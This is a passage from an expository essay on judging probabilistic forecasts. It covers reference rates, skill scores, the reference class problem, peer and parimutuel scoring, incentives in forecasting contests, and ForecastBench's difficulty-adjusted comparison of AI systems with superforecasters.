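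### A proper rule that can't do without b

Winkler's rule keeps forecasters honest for any choice of b, but it doesn't let b cancel. On the invented record, the average scores are:

| Reference rates | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on the first ten, 50% on the others | 0 | 0.0494 | 0.0490 | 0.0556 |
| 40% on the first ten, 50% on the others | −0.281 | −0.014 | −0.008 | 0 |

In the first row B is narrowly ahead of C, although C has the better Brier score. In the second row C is ahead. The two rows use the same forecasts and outcomes, and differ only in the judge's opinion of what was likely on ten of the questions.

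On the Brier score, C beat B by a total of 0.075 on the first ten questions and lost by 0.025 on the others. With a reference rate of 10%, Winkler's rule divides the first difference by 0.81 and the second by 0.25, so C's deficit becomes 0.100 and outweighs its advantage of 0.093. With a reference rate of 40%, the first divisor falls to 0.36, and C's advantage on the first ten questions grows to 0.208.

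In terms of Schervish's theorem, the reference rate b in Winkler's rule helps determine how much each user's mistakes count. The rule gives a weight of 1/(1 − b)² to users with thresholds above b and 1/b² to those with thresholds below it. When b is 10%, those weights are about 1.2 and 100. A judge who uses the rule therefore needs a better reason for choosing b than one who only subtracts the reference forecast's score.

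Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009) generalize this idea in *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*. They observe that the usual scoring rules have a built-in reference forecast. For the Brier and log scores, that forecast gives every outcome the same probability, which for a yes-or-no question is B's 50%. They extend two known families of scores, the power and pseudospherical scores, to construct strictly proper rules that let the user choose the reference forecast.

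For yes-or-no questions, the quadratic member of the power family with a baseline is the gain over b, divided by 2b(1 − b). That divisor depends on neither the forecast nor the outcome, so the rule is proper for the same reason as Jolliffe and Stephenson's skill score with a constant divisor. On the invented record, with reference rates of 10% and 50%, the scores are D 0.250, C 0.241, B 0.222 and A 0. C is ahead of B here, while Winkler's rule put B ahead with the same reference rates. The quadratic rule divides by 0.18 on the first ten questions and 0.5 on the others, so it gives more weight to the first ten, which Winkler's rule plays down.

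Dividing by 2b(1 − b), where b is the reference rate, makes a large difference for rare events. A forecaster who correctly says 1% when the reference rate is 0.1% expects a smaller Brier gain than one who correctly says 51% when it is 50%. After the division, the first expects about 200 times as much as the second. Whether rare events should get this much extra weight depends on what the forecasts are for.

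Jose and colleagues' families of rules have a baseline and are also sensitive to distance, which matters when the possible answers have an order. If a bridge opens in 2031, a forecaster who put most of her probability on 2030 was closer than one who put it on 2040, yet the log score depends only on the probability each gave to 2031. A common remedy, which Gneiting and Raftery describe for quantities in general, is to turn the forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions (will it open by the end of 2030, by the end of 2031, and so on) and add up the Brier scores. *Weighted Scoring Rules and Convex Risk Measures* (Smith and Bickel, 2022) presents two classes of proper rules with a baseline that are wider than Jose and colleagues' families, so many different rules are proper and score zero at b.

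### The log score as a weight of evidence

With the log score, subtraction alone gives a number with a meaning of its own. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so a forecaster's gain over a reference forecast is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. For D against A, the total is

4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 5.55 − 2.43 = 3.11,

with nothing to add for the ten questions on which they agreed. Raising e to the power 3.11 gives back the ratio of about 22 from the previous section.

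Gneiting and Raftery credit I. J. Good with noticing in 1952 that this difference, which he called the weight of evidence, is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence should multiply the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose a reader was sure that either A's or D's probabilities were exactly right and began with even odds. She should now favor D by 22 to 1, a probability of about 96%. Another reader, who began 100 to 1 in favor of A, should still favor A, by about 4.5 to 1. The two readers started and ended with different odds, but they can agree completely about how much the twenty outcomes should change those odds.

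The ratio also has a betting interpretation. Suppose A offers fair odds based on A's probabilities. D starts with one unit of money and bets all of it on each question in turn, splitting it between yes and no according to D's probabilities. D finishes with 22 units. By the rule for Choe and Ramdas's gambler, the chance of D finishing with at least 22 units would be at most one in 22 if A's probabilities were right.

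Likelihood ratios multiply along a chain because the reference cancels. D beats B by about 1.2 to 1 and B beats A by about 18 to 1, and the product of the unrounded figures is D's 22 to 1 over A. So most of D's apparent success comes from being compared with A. B, who said 50% to everything, did nearly as well against A, and the record is only weak evidence that D is better than B.

Dividing the log gain by the reference forecast's total loses this interpretation, as Wheatcroft complains. D's gain of 3.11 is 18.6% of A's total penalty of 16.8, but a reader needs the total as well as the percentage to recover the ratio of 22 to 1. If A's penalty had been 1.0, the same 18.6% would have meant a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. Pohle and colleagues, who defend skill scores for other rules, leave the log score out of their definition. For continuous quantities, the log score can be positive or negative,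 so a percentage of it makes no sense.

The multiplication can also give the wrong ratio when the questions are related. If forecasters state each probability after learning the earlier outcomes, the product is the probability they gave to the whole sequence, even if the events depend on one another. A and D gave all their forecasts in advance, so the product is right only if they regarded the questions as independent. Suppose instead that the four events that happened had a single cause and could only happen together. They would then count as one event, D would have given it four times the probability A did, and the ratio would be 4 × (0.6/0.9)⁶, or about 0.35, which favors A by nearly 3 to 1.

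## Where a reference rate comes from, and what follows when people dispute it

D's record looks skilled if the obvious figure for the first ten questions was 10%, and ordinary if it was 40%. Sensible people could easily arrive at either figure. Suppose each question asked whether it would rain in the dry town on the day after a wet day. It rains there on one day in ten, but wet days tend to come together, and after a wet day it rains again, say, four times in ten. Two judges could use the same weather records and count correctly, yet one would get 10% by counting all days and the other 40% by counting only the days that follow rain.

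### One event, many classes

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a frequency. Any event belongs to many such sets, as John Venn observed in 1866, and the frequencies in them differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a version of an old puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only 10 paid. Of the 10 Boy Scouts there, 9 paid, and of the 3 Canadians, 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether we count him as an attendee, a scout or a Canadian. (The numbers as printed actually give the answer away. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both, and that can only be Alfred. With one more payer in the crowd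 the puzzle is real.)

Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This favors 40% in the rain example, because the days after rain are a subset of all days. It doesn't help with Alfred, because neither the class of scouts nor the class of Canadians contains the other, and the narrowest class contains only him. Reichenbach thought the only option in such cases was to collect more data on people in both classes. Narrowing the class also quickly reduces the available data. A life insurer who insisted on past customers identical to the new one would find none, and a judge who wanted October days after rain with a west wind might find six.

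In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects nearly every theory of probability, although it is usually thought to trouble only frequentists, who define probability as the frequency in some class. Subjectivists define probability as a degree of belief. If they require only that beliefs obey the laws of probability, they avoid the problem but have no reason to prefer a probability of 10% to one of 90%. If they add that beliefs should follow known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. The classical view counts equally possible cases, so it similarly depends on how one divides the cases. Hájek concludes that the theories that avoid the problem do so by giving no guidance.

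He offers a partial solution. If every probability is conditional on something, then "10% given that it is a day in this town" and "40% given that it is a day after rain" are both true and don't conflict. But this leaves open which of them a person should use, as he concedes, and the judge of D's record has the same problem.

Roth and Tolbert have the best reply, though it applies only to people who make many forecasts. Suppose two hospitals' models estimate each of 10,000 patients' chance of readmission, and their estimates differ by more than ten percentage points for 2,000 patients. One model must give the higher figure for at least 1,000 of them. The two models' average predictions for that group are more than ten points apart, so the observed frequency must be more than five points away from at least one of them. If the 1,000 patients' outcomes are independent, the standard deviation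 of that frequency is less than two points, so the data will nearly always show that at least one model is wrong.

The hospital can then shift the faulty predictions by the amount of the error and look for the next disagreement. Each shift lowers the corrected model's Brier score on that group by the square of the shift. Since a Brier score can't go below zero, the process has to end, and it ends only when large disagreements have become rare. So two models can't stay equally well supported by the evidence while disagreeing about many people.

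This answers the worry about arbitrary predictions for whole populations. It doesn't show whether Alfred paid, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge, and it requires far more settled cases than most forecasting records contain. The two judges of D, for example, disagree about only ten questions.

### The candidates

The simplest way to get a reference rate is to give every possible outcome the same probability. Metaculus does this in its Baseline score, a rescaled log score that gives 0 for saying 50% on a yes-or-no question and 100 for being certain and right. On a question with N possible answers, a forecast of 1/N for each scores 0. These rates are appealing because nobody needs data or judgment to work them out.

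A baseline b that divides probability equally among the possible answers depends on how the question is worded. If the question is whether a bridge will open by 2031, b is 1/2. If someone splits "no" into "it opens later" and "it never opens", b for an opening by 2031 falls to 1/3, although nothing about the bridge has changed. If the bridge does open by 2031, a forecaster who gave that outcome 40% would score −32 on the first version and +17 on the second. For a numerical question, the baseline is a flat distribution over the permitted range, so a two-dollar window for Tesla's share price has a b of 0.2% if the range runs from 0 to 1,000 dollars and 0.1% if it runs to 2,000.

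Equal probabilities are also easy to beat when events are rare. Someone in the dry town who said 10% every day would average a Baseline score of +53 knowing only the local climate. The average over all settled yes-or-no questions on Metaculus was +13 in November 2023. Harth uses the coin and Tesla examples to make the same case against treating 50% as a universal baseline.

Past frequency, which meteorologists call climatology, removes that advantage. Using it assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, so it is subject to the reference class problem and becomes inaccurate when conditions change. If an event has never happened, the record contains only non-events. Past frequency can also be easy to beat. Keyel and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models*, call the grand mean "the lowest bar" for forecasts of West Nile virus and want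 modelers to test their models against several simple methods together.

The frequency should come from earlier data. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that taking it from the sample under study makes the reference forecast look too good, because that forecast has already used the outcomes it is scored on. If no earlier data exist, they suggest leaving each outcome out when calculating its own reference rate. This can matter a lot in a short record. D's skill was 1% against a constant 45%, the frequency in all twenty questions. Computing each question's rate from the other nineteen worsens the reference's Brier score from 0.2475 to 0.274 and raises D's skill to about 11%.

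When conditions change slowly, the latest observation may be a better guide than the long-run average. A persistence forecast says that things will stay as they are. The baseline in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* took the most recent week's deaths in the United States as its central forecast and based its uncertainty on earlier weekly changes. A trend forecast assumes instead that the recent rate of change will continue. The two can be very far apart. If a region had 1,000 cases last week and 1,500 this week, persistence gives 1,500 cases four weeks from now, while continuing the latest growth rate gives about 7,600. Persistence misses the start of a wave, and the trend misses its peak. (People who forecast AI capability face the same choice when they decide whether to extend a trend line.)

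Murphy (1992) wrote in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that it is "generally agreed" among meteorologists that the most accurate naive method should be the reference. He complained that few people followed this rule in practice, although researchers had known for some thirty years that a mixture of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone.

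Suppose the temperature varies around its long-run average with a variance of 1, and the correlation between today's and tomorrow's temperatures is r, which is between 0 and 1. Climatology, which forecasts the average, has a mean squared error of 1. Persistence, which forecasts that tomorrow will match today, has an error of 2(1 − r), which is smaller only if r is above one half. A mixture of the two, which starts from the average and adds r times today's departure from it, has an error of 1 − r², which is never larger than either. If r is one half, the errors are 1, 1 and 0.75. A weather service with an error of 0.6 could then claim 40% skill against climatology or persistence, but only 20% against the mixture.

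Murphy's rule makes it harder for forecasters to choose a reference that makes their forecasts look good, but it leaves two problems. First, "naive" has no clear boundary. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, the EPIFORGE 2020 guidelines, advises modelers to compare themselves with a published model if one has already improved on the simple methods, which makes the reference another forecaster. Second, the most accurate method depends on what one averages over. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) tested forecasting methods on 1,887 business customers of the marketplace company they work for. The company's existing method ranked second of 19 at forecasting the market total but 23rd of 25 at forecasting individual customers, so it would be a demanding reference only for the first task.

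The remaining source for a reference rate is other people's opinion, taken from a market price or a survey. Metaculus's older Relative score, for example, compared each forecaster with the median of the others. Such a rate can include information that no frequency captures, provided those people had the information and a reason to use it. Prices also have their own distortions. If money tied up in a contract earns nothing and interest rates are 4%, a dollar due in five years is worth about 82 cents today, so even a buyer who is certain of winning won't pay more than that.

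Unlike the other candidates, common opinion is a test of whether a forecaster knew something that other people didn't believe. She might still have read it off a table, a possibility that is ruled out only if she also beats the best simple method. If most townspeople think that rain is equally likely on all days, D's 40% was news to them, even though anyone with the weather records could have worked it out in an afternoon.

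### How much the choice changes

Epidemic forecasting provides the clearest evidence, because dozens of teams send forecasts of the same disease to a shared collection, or hub. *Mind the Baseline* (2025) compared ten kinds of baseline on hub forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which baseline was used. None of the ten met all the paper's criteria for a suitable baseline. A baseline could also be well calibrated without forecasting well, as the example of C's constant 45% suggests.

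When people dispute the reference rate, a result against a single baseline is hard to interpret. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), 6 of 23 models beat the official baseline in the first season. This might mean that most models were poor or that the baseline was good. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* says that the right baseline for an epidemic "is not obvious" and that the choice affects the scores.

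*Mind the Baseline* also found that the order of the models changed substantially under some baselines. The choice of baseline can't change the order if forecasters answer the same questions and the judge subtracts the baseline's score or divides every average by the same number. Two common practices break those conditions, and an invented example shows both. Its numbers are average errors, so lower is better, and its season has equally many weeks of each kind.

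| | Weeks of rapid change | Quiet weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 40 |
| Model Y | 80 | 30 |
| Persistence | 100 | 25 |
| Seasonal average | 50 | 60 |

Suppose X's team submitted forecasts only in the weeks of rapid change and Y's team only in the quiet ones. Relative to persistence, X's error is 0.6 and Y's is 1.2, so X looks better. Relative to the seasonal average, X's error is 1.2 and Y's is 0.5, so Y looks better. The ranking reverses because different weeks are hard for each baseline to predict. Missed weeks are normal in the hubs, and the American COVID-19 evaluation accepted models that had submitted forecasts for as few as 47 of 79 weeks.

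Suppose both teams forecast every week, and the judge calculates the ratio for each kind of week separately before averaging. Against persistence, X averages 1.10 and Y 1.00. Against the seasonal average, X averages 0.93 and Y 1.05. The order reverses again, even though both models faced the same questions, because dividing by the baseline gives more weight to weeks when that baseline did well. The plain averages, 50 for X and 55 for Y, don't depend on any baseline.

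Comparing each pair of models only on the forecasts they both made partly corrects for missing weeks. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* uses ratios from such comparisons for European COVID-19 forecasts, then scales them to a reference. The scaling divides every model's result by the same number, so it can't change their order.

### Two islands and a false skill

A reference rate can also mislead when the same rate is used for every place. Hamill and Juras imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasters can do no better than know each island's climate. They drew daily temperatures from a bell curve centered on +α for the first island and −α for the second, both with a standard deviation of 1. They drew each island's forecasts at random from the same curve as its temperatures. The event being forecast was a temperature above zero. Over 40,000 simulated days, the forecasts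 should have shown no skill.

When Hamill and Juras pooled the two islands and used the overall frequency as the reference, the forecasts appeared skilled, and more so the further apart the climates were. If α is 1, the event happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and the pooled frequency is 50%. Someone who knows only the two climates has an expected Brier score of 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.13, while the reference scores 0.25, so the apparent skill is 47%. If α is 2, the apparent skill is 91%. In Murphy's three-way split, the forecasts have high resolution, and all of it comes from knowing which island one is on.

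The false skill also makes a good model hard to tell from a mediocre one, because every forecaster scores close to perfect when the climates are very distinct.

Pooling can distort the result even when some of the skill is real. In a second simulation, Hamill and Juras made the forecasts worthless for one island and good for the other. They used the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts that is 1 for perfect forecasts and about 0 for random guessing. The good island scored 0.53 and the bad one 0, but the pooled score was 0.50 because the event was much more common on the good island, which produced over 98% of the correct warnings. For real forecasts of heavier winter rain across the United States from 1979 to 2003, the pooled score was about 0.42, but it fell to 0.28 when they grouped places with similar rainfall and averaged the groups' scores.

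They mainly advise scoring each climate separately and, if a single number is needed, averaging the results. They also suggest redefining the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature in the top tenth for that island, and checking that a forecast of pure climatology scores zero. This last check takes little work and would have revealed the problem with the islands. When separate skill scores are averaged, the ranking of two forecasters can depend on the reference, as it did for X and Y, but they don't discuss this drawback.

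D's record shows the same effect as the two islands, on a smaller scale. D's 1% skill against the pooled frequency of 45% disappears when the reference is each group's own frequency. D gave every event within a group the same probability, so D did not distinguish wet days from dry ones within a group, and all of D's resolution comes from telling the two groups apart.

A sorted the questions into the same two groups, so D's advantage over A comes entirely from the probability D assigned to the first group. Whether that was an achievement depends on whether people already knew the climates. Hamill and Juras could stipulate that everybody on the planet did. D repeated common knowledge if everybody in the dry town knew that rain follows rain four times in ten, but discovered something useful about ten of the questions if nobody had worked that out.

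### Judging a record when b is in dispute

Judges can avoid some of the dispute by writing down b before anyone knows the outcomes. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the verdict can look for another baseline, and the influenza results suggest that they will usually find one that changes it. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the team fixed only the persistence baseline in advance. It added a trend baseline and a smoothing method later, when it saw that it needed less naive comparisons, and labeled them as additions. Baselines added later can be reasonable, but readers need to know which ones they are.

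As one of Harth's readers suggested, somebody other than the forecaster should set b. But critics have an incentive to make her forecasts look ordinary. Each proposed rate should therefore come with the class of cases or the method behind it, so that others can recalculate it. The EPIFORGE guidelines likewise ask modelers to justify their choice of comparison, but acknowledge that a new disease may not have one.

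If several rates remain after this, the judge can report results for all of them. The table shows each forecaster's average gain in Brier score over the reference as b varies from 10% to 40% on the first ten questions and stays at 50% on the other ten.

| b on the first ten questions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.0425 | 0.045 |
| 20% | −0.025 | 0.015 | 0.0175 | 0.020 |
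| 30% | −0.040 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 40% | −0.045 | −0.005 | −0.0025 | 0 |

The order is D, C, B, A in every row, because b cancels. D also always does at least as well as the reference, which A never beats. These conclusions don't depend on how the dispute is settled. The claim that B and C did better than common opinion does depend on it, because the claim is true in the first row and false in the last. So does the size of D's gain, which ranges from zero to 0.045.

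A judge can also report the point at which a verdict changes. If a forecaster says p on a group of questions and a share f of the events happen, her gain over b on that group is

(b − f)² − (p − f)² per question,

so she beats b only if b was further from f than p was. B said 50% on the first ten questions and 40% of the events happened, so B beat any reference rate below 30% or above 50%. A reader who thinks the obvious figure was 15% can see at once that B did better than that, and a reader who thinks it was 35% can see the reverse. Neither has to accept the other's b or trust the judge to have chosen a fair range.

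Varying b doesn't account for luck, which needs a separate calculation. D's gain is never negative in the table because D happened to match the observed frequency.

Over a longer series, the judges can also treat their reference rates as forecasts and score them. On the first ten questions, a constant 10% has a Brier score of 0.33 and a constant 40% has 0.24. By MacKay's rule of thumb, about 44 independent questions are usually enough to separate two rates thirty points apart, so a few dozen more wet days would probably show which judge had the better rate. This is Roth and Tolbert's method on a small scale, and it gives the judges a reason to adopt the better-scoring rate for the next set of questions. But it can't show what the townspeople believed when D made the forecasts, so if b was supposed to represent common opinion, 10% may have been the right reference rate even though it was a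 poor forecast.

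## Other forecasters as the reference

Judges who can't agree on b could instead compare the forecasters with one another. Metaculus does this with its Peer score, which takes a forecaster's log score, subtracts the average log score of everyone else who answered the question, and multiplies the result by 100.

Suppose only A, B and D had answered one of the first ten invented questions, with forecasts of 10%, 50% and 40%. If the event happens, D's log score is −0.916 and the average of A's and B's is −1.498, so D gets 100 × 0.582 = 58.2.

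| Peer score | A | B | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the event happens | −149.8 | 91.6 | 58.2 | 0 |
| If it doesn't | 49.7 | −38.5 | −11.2 | 0 |
| Total over the first ten questions | −301.2 | 135.5 | 165.7 | 0 |

With n forecasters, the scores always sum to zero, because each person's log score adds once to their own total and subtracts 1/(n − 1) of its value from each of the n − 1 others. The rule is also proper, because forecasters can't change the average of the others' log scores, just as they can't change the score of a reference forecast.

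That argument assumes the others don't learn from her. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that anyone who explains her reasoning helps the people she will be compared with. They found that nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on no more than about a fifth of their questions, and one told them that keeping quiet was deliberate.

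### A good score in a bad group

Three people give an event a 1%, 2% and 4% chance, and in another group three people say 24%, 48% and 96%. If the event happens in both cases, the people who said 4% and 96% each get a Peer score of +104, even though one thought the event almost impossible and the other thought it almost certain. Their scores are equal because the Peer score depends only on the ratios between the forecasts in each group.

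A Peer score therefore can't show that a whole group forecast poorly. In Nikos Bosse's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, the essay about Odysseus and the oracle, the king's maid tells him that Delphi is the best oracle in Greece, and he objects that the others might all be terrible.

A positive score doesn't show independent knowledge either. If a newcomer copies the average of A, B and D, which is 33.3%, her Brier score is 0.029 better than their average score whether or not the event happens. This gain equals the variance of their three forecasts, so she always gets it when they disagree. Sempere and Lawsen prove the general result for Brier scores. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions to prevent such copying. Sempere and Lawsen also describe a cruder trick, making bad forecasts from puppet accounts, which worsens the average score the site compares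 a forecaster with.

### Exposing a forecaster who knows nothing

Someone who knows nothing can pass a calibration test by randomizing, as Foster and Vohra proved, and later theorists extended the result to a wide class of tests that examine a single forecaster. Two papers from 2008 found that comparing two forecasters can prevent this, which is a large advantage over testing one alone.

In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein consider two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probability of every event. Both forecast each event after seeing how the earlier ones turned out. The tester doesn't know the true probabilities, or which forecaster does. She multiplies the likelihood ratios across events and picks the forecaster who gave the whole sequence of outcomes the higher probability.

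An ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass this test by randomizing her forecasts. As with Choe and Ramdas's gambler, the chance that she is ever ahead by 20 to 1 is at most one in 20. She also loses ground on average whenever her forecast differs from the informed one. If every event has a 50% chance and she is always ten points off, the logarithm of the ratio moves against her by an average of about 0.02 per question, which adds up to odds of about 20 to 1 against her after 150 questions.

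Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that, with a probability as close to one as the tester likes, either the test picks the informed forecaster or the other forecaster's forecasts were close to hers on all but a limited number of occasions. The limit depends on the precision the tester wants, but not on what the two are forecasting. So if the test picks the wrong person, that person's forecasts were usually nearly as good.

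Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use calibration instead of likelihood. They group occasions by the whole combination of forecasts, and check whether each forecaster is calibrated within every group. For example, C said 45% on all twenty invented questions and was perfectly calibrated. But if we group C's forecasts by what D said, 40% of the events happened in one group and 50% in the other, so C was five points off in both. (Luck could easily explain five points in groups of ten, and the theorem is about infinitely long records.)

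A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is practically certain to pass this test, whatever the others do. If she takes part, the ignorant forecasters fail unless the true probabilities belong to a set that is small in a topological sense. Such a set can still be very likely, which weakens the guarantee. When nobody is informed, Feinberg and Stewart can offer only a variant that several ignorant forecasters can't all manipulate at once, and it also fails some forecasters who know the probabilities.

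Both results need someone in the role of MacKay's fictional savant. They also need a long series in which everyone learns each outcome before making the next forecast, which rules out A to D. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test always produces a winner, even if both forecasters are ignorant, and the result wouldn't show that they were.

### Letting competitors set the odds

Earthquake scientists have tried to get a reference rate from the competing forecasters. The idea grew out of Jiancang Zhuang's *Gambling scores for earthquake predictions and forecasts* (2010), in which each forecaster bets one point on every question. If she gives an earthquake a probability of p, she bets p on yes and 1 − p on no, at odds based on a reference model's probability b. Her profit is p/b − 1 if there is an earthquake and (1 − p)/(1 − b) − 1 if there isn't.

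Jeremy Zechar and Zhuang replaced the reference model with a betting pool in *A parimutuel gambling perspective to compare probabilistic seismicity forecasts* (2014). Everyone's points go into the pool, and those who bet on the right answer divide it in proportion to their bets, as at a racetrack. The profit formulas stay the same, except that b becomes m, the average of all the forecasts, so nobody has to agree on a reference model.

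Francesco Serafini and colleagues proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2022) that the pool is improper in general. The reason is visible in the expected profit. If the true probability is q, a forecaster who says p expects

(p − m)(q − m) / (m(1 − m)).

This is positive for everyone on the same side of the average as q. But among those people, it rewards distance from the average instead of closeness to q. On the first ten invented questions, A, B and D have an average forecast of 33.3%. B gains 0.5 points, D gains 0.2 and A loses 0.7. B comes first by forecasting 50%, although 40% of the events happened and D forecast 40%. The Peer score, which also needs no outside reference, correctly puts D first.

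The pool does work when exactly two people compete. Their profits are then equal and opposite, and the one who states the true probability expects (q − m)²/(m(1 − m)), which is never negative. Serafini and colleagues warn that people can misuse the score even in this two-person case, where it is proper. For instance, a judge might match several candidates one at a time against the same opponent and then rank their profits. If the opponent says 10% and the true probability is 40%, a candidate who says 33% expects a profit of 0.126, while one who says 40% expects only 0.120.

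Zhuang's original version, with a fixed b, has a worse problem because the expected profit is a straight line in p. A forecaster whose probability of an earthquake is even slightly above the model's should therefore bet everything on yes. Adding up the logarithms of the returns instead removes this incentive, because it turns the profit into a log score measured against b. D's imaginary bettor in the section on skill scores did the same by betting the whole fortune on each question.

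### When only first place pays

A proper score can also stop rewarding honesty when a prize goes only to the forecaster with the best score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters. The first believes an event has an 80% chance, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

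In a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler, two forecasters care partly about their scores and partly about beating each other, and they typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, said he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Lewis notes that counting a forecaster's "top ten finishes" would also reward overconfidence, because overconfidence can amplify good luck in the short run, even though it hurts her in the long run.

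No contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula can give everyone a strict incentive to be honest. There are only finitely many possible winners for each set of outcomes, but infinitely many probabilities to report, so some changes to a report can't affect who wins. Witkowski and colleagues therefore add a lottery. On a single question with n forecasters, each one wins the prize with probability

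1/n + (her score − average score of the others)/n,

where the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. These probabilities are never negative and add up to one. A forecaster who wants the best chance of winning now has to maximize her own expected score, which she does by being honest. With several questions, the organizer picks one at random and runs its lottery.

The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. If A, B and D competed on the first ten questions, D would have a 35% chance of the prize, B 34.5% and A 30.5%, which is barely different from drawing lots. With n entrants, even a perfect forecaster's chance can't exceed 2/n, or 2% with a hundred entrants.

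A second version holds a separate lottery for every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. She has a reason to be honest as long as learning the answer to one question wouldn't change her mind about the others. But the lotteries add a lot of noise. In MacKay's example of a savant and a rival who is always ten points off, the savant would win 50.5% of the lotteries, and her expected lead would reach two standard deviations only after about 40,000 questions, while comparing Brier scores directly takes 400 questions. Neither version works with the log score, because the lottery needs a score with a limited range.

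Metaculus chose a different compromise. It divides prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. Squaring gives forecasters a reason to answer every question and to answer early, but it also rewards risk, because the expected square of a total is the square of its expected value plus its variance. For a skilled forecaster answering N independent questions, the squared expected value grows like N² and the variance like N, so the reward for gambling matters less as the tournament gets longer.

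### Adjusting for difficulty

The comparisons so far assume that everyone answers the same questions. When forecasters can choose, a raw average rewards them for avoiding the hard ones. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p) should, to protect that average, skip any question with a true probability between p and 1 − p, even if she knows that probability exactly. The oracle of Delphi, whose average is 0.085, should skip every question between 9.4% and 90.6%. Any forecast she makes between about 30% and 70% will worsen her average whatever the outcome.

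Peer scores help correct for question difficulty, because a hard question is hard for everyone who answers it. But someone who chooses questions that attract mostly experts is compared with stronger forecasters. *An IRT forecasting model* addresses this with a method from school testing, in which a statistical model estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together.

ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with people, uses a similar adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and half are generated automatically from databases, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month. The human standard is a group of 39 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, who answered one set of questions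 in July 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the published code and data, describes how the main leaderboard worked in August 2026:

1. For each market question, subtract the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due from the forecaster's squared error. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on their 57 settled market questions and the market averaged 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.
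2. For each database question, which has no market price, estimate a difficulty from everyone's results and subtract that instead.
3. Average the results for each type of question separately. A system must have answered at least 95% of the questions, and the leaderboard enters 50% for any it missed.
4. Add back the average difficulty of all the questions of that type, which makes the result look like an ordinary Brier score again. For the superforecasters' market questions, −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596.
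5. Convert this to the Brier Index, (1 − √score) × 100, on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% normally earns 50. The superforecasters get 75.6.
6. Average the two types of question with equal weight.

The estimate in the second step treats each squared error as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question, and noise, and finds the numbers that fit best. Suppose Ana's squared error averages 0.10 on one set of questions and Ben's averages 0.20 on another. Cleo answered both sets, averaging 0.12 on Ana's and 0.25 on Ben's. Ana beat Cleo by 0.02 and Ben beat her by 0.05, so the model rates Ben 0.03 better than Ana despite his worse raw score. If Cleo knows little about the subjects in Ben's set, the model overrates Ben.

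Long chains of this kind connect the AI systems to the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, the best model on the leaderboard in October 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters. The comparison relied entirely on other models that had answered some of GPT-4.5's questions and some of the superforecasters' questions.

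The last conversion makes the scale easier to read, but for a single question it amounts to the average-distance rule, which is not proper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first claimed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the conversion was strictly proper, then corrected the claim after readers objected. In their example with ten independent questions, the report with the best expected score is already very close to the honest one, and ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions.

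### When the adjustment fails

Subtracting a difficulty is fair only if a forecaster's lead or deficit would be the same on easy and hard questions. This isn't true of a forecaster who always says 50%. If market prices are accurate, her expected Brier score is 0.20 worse than the market's on questions priced at 95% and equal to it on questions priced at 50%, so her adjusted score depends heavily on which questions she was given.

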